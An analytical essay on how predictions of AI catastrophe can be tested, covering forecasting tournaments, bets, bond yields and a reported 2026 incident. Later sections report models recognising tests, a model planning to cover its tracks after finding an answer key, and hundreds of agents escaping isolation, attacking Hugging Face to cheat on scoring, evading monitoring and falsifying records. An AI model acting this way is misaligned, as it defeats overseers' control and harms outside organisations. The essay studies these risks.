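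The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 questions, which covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI. The two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but no more accurate than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

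The institute then checked whether the people with the best short-term scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. For AI and the other dangers, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. So short-term accuracy is not a reason to prefer either the low figure or the high one, although it is often cited in favor of the low one. But the test used 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and could easily have missed a modest relationship.

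Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts about extinction is over the harm claim, which none of the four results in the table tests. A pessimist might argue that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction depends on their low estimate of AI progress, which events have now contradicted. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or changes the world as much as that would. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. Even if everyone were certain of AGI by 2070, the experts' figure would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

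More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A yes would count against both groups, but it would again be evidence mostly about AGI's arrival.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The tournament's organizers couldn't reward accuracy on questions about the years after 2030, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. In this method, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organizer divides good forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. The idea is that if you expect the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the true one.

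Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without doing careful work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are each asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who alone gives a different answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

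Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people for forecasts less than four weeks ahead, on matters such as COVID cases, oil prices and the weather. They offered one group $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts, as measured by Brier scores, and a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group they drew the winners at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the panel-matching group did as well as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

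This is a good result for questions about next month, where half an hour of research improves a forecast. For extinction, the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor question both assumptions. More research may not bring anyone closer to the right probability of extinction, and forecasters can now base their guesses on the medians the institute has published.

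The mathematics in the original paper shows how this could go wrong. Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best answer is then

answer = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

In the model, every forecaster starts with unbiased information, so she expects the others to see roughly what she sees, and her own estimate matches the one she expects from them. But a forecaster might believe the risk is 5 percent and know that the superforecasters in the last tournament said 0.38 percent. If she expects them to say 0.38 percent again, and her own belief and their expected answer have equal weight, she will say about 2.7 percent. The next forecaster may then take her lower answer as independent support for the 0.38 percent figure.

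The tournament asked people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's, which partly avoids this problem. People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, a result that skeptics like to quote. Among the top fifth at reciprocal scoring, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The experts' median was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all experts.

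If skill at predicting others' forecasts is correlated with accuracy about distant events, these lower figures deserve more weight. But nobody knows whether it is, and the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, not by predicting experts better. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which would raise the score of anyone whose own estimate was already low.

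### Later opinions and internal consistency

A *self-resolving market* applies the same idea to trading. Traders bet on a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The organizer closes the market at a random moment and treats the last trader's estimate as the answer. Earlier traders make money if they moved the price toward that estimate. Since nobody knows who will trade last, each trader has a reason to reveal information that would persuade a well-informed later trader.

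The weakness is that a price can last because everyone expects it to, even if it is wrong. John Maynard Keynes compared investors to people who enter a newspaper's beauty contest and try to pick the faces that other entrants will pick. Karger and colleagues also cite Waggoner and Chen's theoretical result that an organizer who pays two people for giving similar answers learns what they both know to be common knowledge. If only one person knows of a flaw in an AI company's safety plan and can't convince others of it, she loses money by betting on what she knows.

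Organizers can also ask forecasters now to predict what probability forecasters will give in 2031 to a catastrophe by 2100, a prediction that can be checked in five years. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who gives 20 percent today but expects forecasters she trusts to give 10 percent in 2031 should either lower her estimate now or explain what mistake they will make. But the result will show only what forecasters believe in 2031, and they could be as wrong then as people are today.

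Other checks can be made right away, because they test whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than the chance by 2100. Molly Hickman's example of the skeptic and the cyberattack was a check of this kind.

We can try the same thing on the superforecasters' answers about AGI. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 0.225 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance if AGI arrives by 2070, can give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5 percent chance. If she thinks AGI by then is more likely than not, one of her numbers has to change. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs. The question about AGI also didn't say that AI must be the cause of the extinction, so the true limit is somewhat looser.)

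If a set of forecasts fails one of these checks, something is wrong with it. Passing them all proves little, because a person who answers zero to every question about disaster would also pass. The checks are best at catching people who chose a number for its effect on an audience without working out what else it commits them to.

### Bets paid in advance

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, since the pessimist couldn't collect afterward. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on the surface of the Earth then.

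The chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even depends on the interest rate. He receives $100 in 2017 and has to repay $200 in 2030 only if the world survives, so ignoring interest, he breaks even at a 50 percent chance of doom. But most people would rather have $100 in 2017 than in 2030, because they could invest it. If the *real* interest rate (the rate above inflation) is *r*, $100 in 2017 is worth 100 × (1 + *r*)^13 dollars in 2030. He breaks even when that equals 200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is his probability that the world will end.

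| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At 5.5 percent interest, $100 doubles in 13 years, so someone could make the bet without believing in doom. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

Even the higher figures in the table are right only if Yudkowsky couldn't borrow the money elsewhere. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differs from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the world ends either. Caplan's offer amounts to a loan at 5.5 percent above inflation, so Yudkowsky should prefer it to a bank loan only if the bank would charge him more than that, whether or not he expects the world to end.

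Yudkowsky also cautioned that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting Caplan's luck to save the world.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation. Because less than four years remained, Colburn is in effect borrowing at a rate of at least 19 percent a year above inflation. To break even, someone who could invest at 5 percent would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 at nearly 40 percent or more. This is better evidence of sincere belief than the first bet, since few people with good credit would take such an expensive loan. But a public bet brings publicity, which a campaigner might think worth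 the interest.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, though he thinks they obviously should if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but it is much weaker against someone who gives it a 20 percent chance over ten years. For her, the chance of never having to repay makes a ten-year loan cheaper by only about 2.2 percentage points a year, and she would still have an 80 percent chance of having to repay it. She may also want to spend the decade trying to prevent the catastrophe, and if she succeeds, she will still owe the money.

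A less famous bet comes closer to testing the harm claim. A commenter on Caplan's post, entirelyuseless, reports paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both happening is less than 1 percent. If he thought such an AI was 80 percent likely, he would have to give the world less than a 1.25 percent chance of surviving it. But the bet has no deadline, so it may never be settled.

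People can avoid the problem of collecting winnings by betting on something that should happen earlier. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 60,000/300,000, or 20 percent, and a dollar is worth the same to them whoever wins.

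If AI has made everyone much richer, MacAskill's side may value its winnings less. If the winnings were worth only half as much to them after such a boom, they would need a 33 percent chance of winning to break even. Still, both sides can expect to be alive and able to collect, the amounts are large, and a public statistic will settle the bet. But the bet can't settle the claim about harm, because participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

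### Interest rates as a test of short timelines

Few people bet on the end of the world, but millions lend and borrow for decades at a time. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that their behavior contains a forecast. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, and if they expect it to kill them, they have less reason still. In both cases lenders would demand a higher interest rate. In the simplest version of the theory,

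real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *a* × yearly growth in consumption

where *a* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and *a* is 1, the real rate is 3 percent. If people came to expect growth of 10 percent, it would rise to 11.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish develop the argument formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They had noticed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation as a forecaster and investors lose money when they are wrong.

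But it is a test only of high probabilities over short periods, as the extinction term in the formula shows.

| Belief about extinction | Addition to the yearly interest rate |
|---|---|
| 3% over 75 years | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10% over 75 years | 0.14 percentage points |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.0 percentage points |
| 50% over 10 years | 6.7 percentage points |

If every investor adopted the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent for this century, the effect on interest rates would be impossible to pick out from the other things that move them. Low rates are evidence that investors don't expect doom or a vast boom within a decade or two, but they are almost no help in deciding between 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

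The growth part of the formula has its own difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI makes today's goods cheap, people will want to spend sooner, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if AI creates things that nobody can buy now, such as a cure for aging, people may want to save for them, which would push interest rates down. Workers who save because they fear AI will take their jobs would also push rates down.

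In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases from four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates investors earn on these bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mostly around releases that a crowd of forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress.

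Investors therefore seem to be paying attention to AI, but yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that they should have risen. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats the reasoning that both abundance and extinction should raise long-term rates, and treats the fall as a puzzle. The usual interpretation is that investors expected less growth after each release. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that lower growth expectations may not fully explain the fall. If news of faster AI progress can lower yields without lowering expectations of growth, then low yields are poor evidence that investors expect AI to progress slowly.

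## Whether clear evidence would come before the danger

If bets and markets can't show whether the warnings are right, people could wait and see. Many who doubt the danger favor some version of this plan. They would let AI development continue, watch the systems closely, and stop if the systems began to look dangerous. The plan works only if signs of danger appear, people read them correctly, and they act while acting still helps. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should expect the plan to work only about half the time.

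### A long middle range or a single first try

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize think warning signs will appear because AI will spend a long time being neither helpless nor unstoppable. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to be able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and they expect developers to use that period to find and fix faults, as engineers did with cars and planes. They say this approach already works for OpenAI, which released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, its models became much better at following instructions, although nobody had found a general solution to alignment.

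Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. The methods then have to work on the first try once the AI is strong enough that it would succeed if it tried. They don't think slow growth would help much. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their captors once fully grown, however long that takes.

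Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no such sharp line unless AI goes from weakness to dominance almost instantly. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds even if AI gains power slowly, because some system will still be the first that could rebel successfully, and nobody will have seen how a system in that position behaves. When engineers load a bridge with 90 tons, they learn a lot about how it will hold 91. An AI with goals of its own might behave very differently once it crosses the line, because only then would a rebellion succeed. Microsoft is a poor example for the same reason. It obeys courts partly because it would lose if it defied them, so its obedience doesn't show what it would do if no court could stop it.

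Still, a long middle range should produce some visible failures, because it would contain many systems, and any that wanted to escape human control would have to recognize that it was too early to try. Suppose 20 successive models have such goals, and each has a 10 percent chance of visibly acting too soon. The chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. If each model's chance is only 1 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. A pessimist who expects no warning therefore has to believe either that the middle range will be short or that the systems in it will be very unlikely to act too soon.

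The length of the middle range matters because it limits how many rounds of repair developers can complete. If they need three months to find a fault, fix it and check the fix, they can complete 16 rounds in four years but only four in one year. If progress at Anthropic has sped up almost twofold, as METR estimated in November, its developers get about half as many rounds as they would have had. So even people who trust developers to repair faults have a reason to worry about acceleration.

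Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent. He compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models have these abilities, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He shares Mechanize's view that developers can learn from weaker systems, but not its confidence that they will have enough time.

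Some observations would favor one side over the other.

| What to watch | Favors a long middle range | Favors a single first try |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that developers have fixed | It stays fixed in more capable models | It returns in a new form as ability grows |
| Behavior when a model has real powers | Much the same as in tests | Worse than in tests |
| Attempts to get around controls | Succeed slightly more often with each model | Nearly always fail, then nearly always succeed |

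Waiting for AI systems to try to get around controls could be fatal. If their attempts fail for years and then suddenly succeed, people will learn too late that they had only one chance. The other two comparisons can be made now, but they depend on the tests being reliable.

### How a test result can mislead

A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognized tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run.

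We can use invented numbers to work out how this affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model with good goals passes a safety test 95 percent of the time. A model with bad goals always passes if it recognizes the test, and passes half the time if it doesn't.

| Tests the model recognizes | Chance that a bad model passes | A pass favors good goals by | A failure favors bad goals by |
|---|---|---|---|
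| 2% | 51% | 1.9 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| 20.6% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

On these assumptions, the increase Apollo and OpenAI measured makes a single pass only slightly less informative, but the difference grows over many tests. Ten independent passes favor good goals by about 500 to 1 at the lower recognition rate and by about 94 to 1 at the higher one. At a recognition rate of 90 percent, passing would provide no evidence about a model's goals, however many tests it passed. The true rate could be higher than the measured one if researchers count only cases where a model writes that it suspects a test.

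A model can also look worse because it recognizes a test, if it can tell that a blackmail scenario is staged and plays along. The better a model is at recognizing tests, the less either side can learn from them.

Tests of ability have a different problem: they can be too easy. If a fairly capable model and a dangerous one would both get nearly every question right, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't show which model it came from. A low score would still be reassuring. METR's time-horizon tasks now have this problem with the strongest models.

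Researchers have had some success in looking beyond a model's outward behavior to its internal activity. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key on a badly configured machine. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and Mythos had no information about it. According to the tool, the model was planning how to cover its tracks. If the translation was accurate, it is much better evidence than any account the model would have given.

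Developers also rely on records of what their systems do, and these can be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. When agents can avoid monitoring, a record that shows no misbehavior is weaker evidence of good behavior than it appears.

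### Smoke without a fire alarm

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that no event would get people to agree that advanced AI was near and that it was time to act. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students answer a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

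A student alone had a 75 percent chance of responding. If each student in a group of three had independently had the same chance, someone would have responded in 98 percent of groups. Someone responded in three of the eight groups. The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so each saw two people who looked calm.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be plenty of signs of danger from AI, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without fear of looking foolish.

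One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that any achievement by AI has two possible explanations. A computer's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 could have meant that AI had made great progress or that chess was easier for a machine than people had thought. Yudkowsky thinks it was mostly the second. The first impressive things a machine does are likely to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most, so a skeptic will always have a reasonable case for dismissing them.

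He also thinks that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to foresee it. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

After a conference panel mostly agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a score of 80 or 90 percent on a test of ambiguous sentences, where the best systems were then scoring 50 to 60. Within months a system scored about 70, which was still below the predicted limit but made the prediction look less safe.

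Some people can read the signs, as Szilard did in 1939, the year Fermi got them wrong. Famous misjudgments like these are easier to remember than correct predictions that something was decades away. The smoke experiment doesn't rule out that groups can learn to respond. People leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because they practiced doing so at school. Companies and governments could agree in advance on which AI results should count as an alarm, as some companies have tried to do with their safety thresholds.

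Yudkowsky's argument is a prediction about how people will behave before dangerous AI arrives, so events before then can count against it. In 2026, people had several opportunities to behave differently than he predicted.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra, who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, each working on its own task, had found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. She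 reports that most of the attackers were trying to get information about the program that scored their tests, so that they could cheat.

The attack began on July 11, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that OpenAI noticed only on July 19, when a different group of agents gained control of one of its own computing clusters. The developer therefore took eight days to see the warning sign. The attack caused no major damage, though 80,000 Hours points out that it might have been far more damaging if the agents had targeted a hospital or a bank.

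Anthropic had this problem too. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins at real organizations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

People disagreed about what the attack meant, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who described the attack as a wake-up call about agents that cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, replied that it was evidence about how well the developer had tested and contained its software, not about whether the software had a will. In Scientific American, the computer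 security expert Alan Woodward denied that the agent had been "running amok".

Dignum has a point about responsibility. She notes that the remedy is alignment research if the agents' goals are the problem, but mandatory testing, reporting and liability if the company was careless. Her reading offers little reassurance about the harm claim, though, because a catastrophe would require both a system that does something terrible and people who fail to stop it, and the July attack is evidence about both.

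Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents weren't hacking at all, but were badly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. He also warns against accepting AI companies' stories about how powerful their products are. The warning is sensible, since OpenAI benefits if people find its models impressive. But the company also admitted to losing control of its own tests, and investigators from two outside groups found that the attack was larger and more organized than Cotra had inferred from OpenAI's first statement. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them went on to attack another company.

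At the other extreme, Cotra writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones already taken. Her surprise is more informative, because she has worried about AI for years and still expected something much milder.

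### Who changed course

There had been signs of trouble before the attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August, counts many incidents over the previous nine months that should have had the same effect. People ignored nearly all of them. The earliest was Anthropic's report in November 2025 that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. This involved people misusing AI rather than AI exceeding its instructions, but it showed what the models could do. The essay treats a set of new letters in August as a hint that people might finally be responding.

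OpenAI halted training of its models after the July attack and again in September, after a research model accessed the internet without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

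In his September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours one Saturday, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slowing down.

The best evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction is that companies that had feuded for years agreed in public, in less than a day, that they were going too fast. The speed suggests that some of their leaders had already thought so and were waiting for someone else to say it, like the students in the smoke-filled room. Once one spoke, the others could follow without looking foolish. But they may also have seen a commercial advantage. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown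 or self-serving.

Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2017. He thought the signs might become so blatant that people would feel able to say AGI was perhaps ten years off, but only very shortly before the end. His prediction is hard to contradict now because a defender can say that the end is close. But if roughly ten more years pass without AGI, people will have agreed to slow down long before the end, and he will have been wrong.

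So far the companies have changed their statements more than their actions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on November 30 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January at the earliest. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

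La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks and that the company assigned over 100 employees to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says smaller research projects will continue during the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling period. That might be enough time to fix known faults, but probably not to solve a hard research problem.

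The companies also kept releasing models. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November. The releases don't contradict what Amodei has asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants companies to go slowly enough to make each step safe, and wants a law that requires it.

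That law would need support from politicians, who have been harder to persuade. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said that critics wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. That same week, though, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive. *The Hugging Face Incident* gave a more hopeful account in July, when members of both parties were proposing to require safety audits, incident reports and a way to shut AI systems down quickly.

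ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg also implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model, which suggests he thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait.

An attack that hurt nobody therefore led to short delays at two companies and a public agreement among four, but no binding rule. A worse incident might do more, and Garekar thinks major legislation is unlikely without one. But the incident would have to be bad enough to frighten governments and mild enough for them to recover from, and the first serious attack may not be both.

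### What each side had said beforehand

After the attack, people with very different theories could all say that it was what they expected. To judge those claims, we have to look at what they wrote before July 2026.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has one of the better forecasting records. *The Hugging Face Incident* summarizes the argument made in the scenario and its supplement. Early chatbots mostly imitated people, but companies would go on to train models to complete long tasks, and this training would give the models goals based on succeeding at those tasks. The models would then pursue success in ways nobody intended. The July agents did this when they broke into another company's systems to help them cheat on a test. The post calls the attack a textbook case. Its author helped write the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the scenario's text and date.

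Barnett and colleagues had also predicted part of the attack. In November 2025 they wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The attack was an elaborate case of reward hacking. Their observation that AI systems are rarely if ever caught plotting to kill everyone also still holds, since the agents were trying to get a better score.

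The attack fits less well with their claim that models were becoming steadily easier to control. The fault they named had been known for years, and it came back in a far more serious form less than eight months after they wrote. According to the table of observations, we should expect this if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about repairs. On the other hand, everyone survived and could learn from the attack, and OpenAI discovered it, investigated and strengthened its defenses, which is how the middle range is supposed to work.

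Yudkowsky and Soares had already counted cheating on coding tasks as evidence for their theory of alien drives, so they can say they expected more cheating. But nothing about the attack clearly favors alien drives over human ones. Cotra found that agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, in what she calls "a very human way". But the agents didn't free-ride on each other's work, which would be unusual in a group of 1,200 people.

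The attack therefore does little to settle the argument between Mechanize and MIRI, because both had given reasons to expect reward hacking. It is stronger evidence against a view common a few years ago, that language models have no goals and will be nice as long as they imitate a nice character. Andreessen's argument that AI doesn't want anything has a similar problem. He could agree with Dignum that the agents had no will of their own, but he would still have to explain why someone who believed this before the attack should have expected hundreds of agents to behave as if they did.

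None of these writers seems to have recorded a probability for an attack of this size by the middle of 2026, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their forecasts. Cotra's account suggests that even worried experts would have given it a low probability. She had been wrong about how many agents took part, how much they communicated, their goals, how far they would go to help each other and whether they would try to falsify their own records.

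In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, he can still say that it could have, just as Coxon can if humanity survives the decade. To test his prediction, evaluators would have to measure whether agents had this ability, without waiting for them to use it.

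It would be easier to check whether the repairs last. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by late October. In November Zvi reported another rise in cyber incidents involving AI, although companies blamed most of them on overloaded systems or hurried software updates. More incidents wouldn't by themselves show that the repairs had failed, because people are also using more agents. If companies reported how many agents they ran and for how long, outsiders could work out whether agents were becoming less likely to break the rules.

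## Acting on a prediction that has not been tested

The attack on Hugging Face did little to settle the dispute over the harm claim, but companies and governments still had to decide what to do next. Premise 4 is that a claim nobody can test in advance should not guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a careful version of this in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to researchers making them or companies using them in their own decisions.

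### What a government owes the people it restricts

Their argument starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, for example, has to explain the ban to the people who would have benefited from those models. Citing forecasters who put the risk at 10 percent doesn't explain it unless the forecasters can say how they arrived at that number.

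Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

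Deducing a probability requires a theory rather than records. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers come close to this with asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Calculations that compare computers with brains, like Cotra's, rest on assumptions with much less support, and they don't address loss of control.

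The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgment. Three-quarters of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction by AI at 1 percent or less, while a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more. Their reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally kill us by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also think, as their thought experiment with two forecasters is meant to show, that a forecaster's record can't tell us whose small probabilities to trust.

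They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Rules that make companies report security incidents would probably qualify, because Hugging Face would have wanted to know quickly about a break-in whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

### The estimates behind a decision not to restrict

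Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander agreed that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to be worthwhile if it is high as well. Incident reporting is worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but it would be a weak response to a 20 percent chance of extinction.

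Their defense is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they examine only reasons forecasts might be too high. This rule is a fair way to decide who has to give reasons, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate. It also leaves out the people an AI developer exposes to danger without asking them. Those people could equally say that the developer is acting on the controversial belief that its product is safe.

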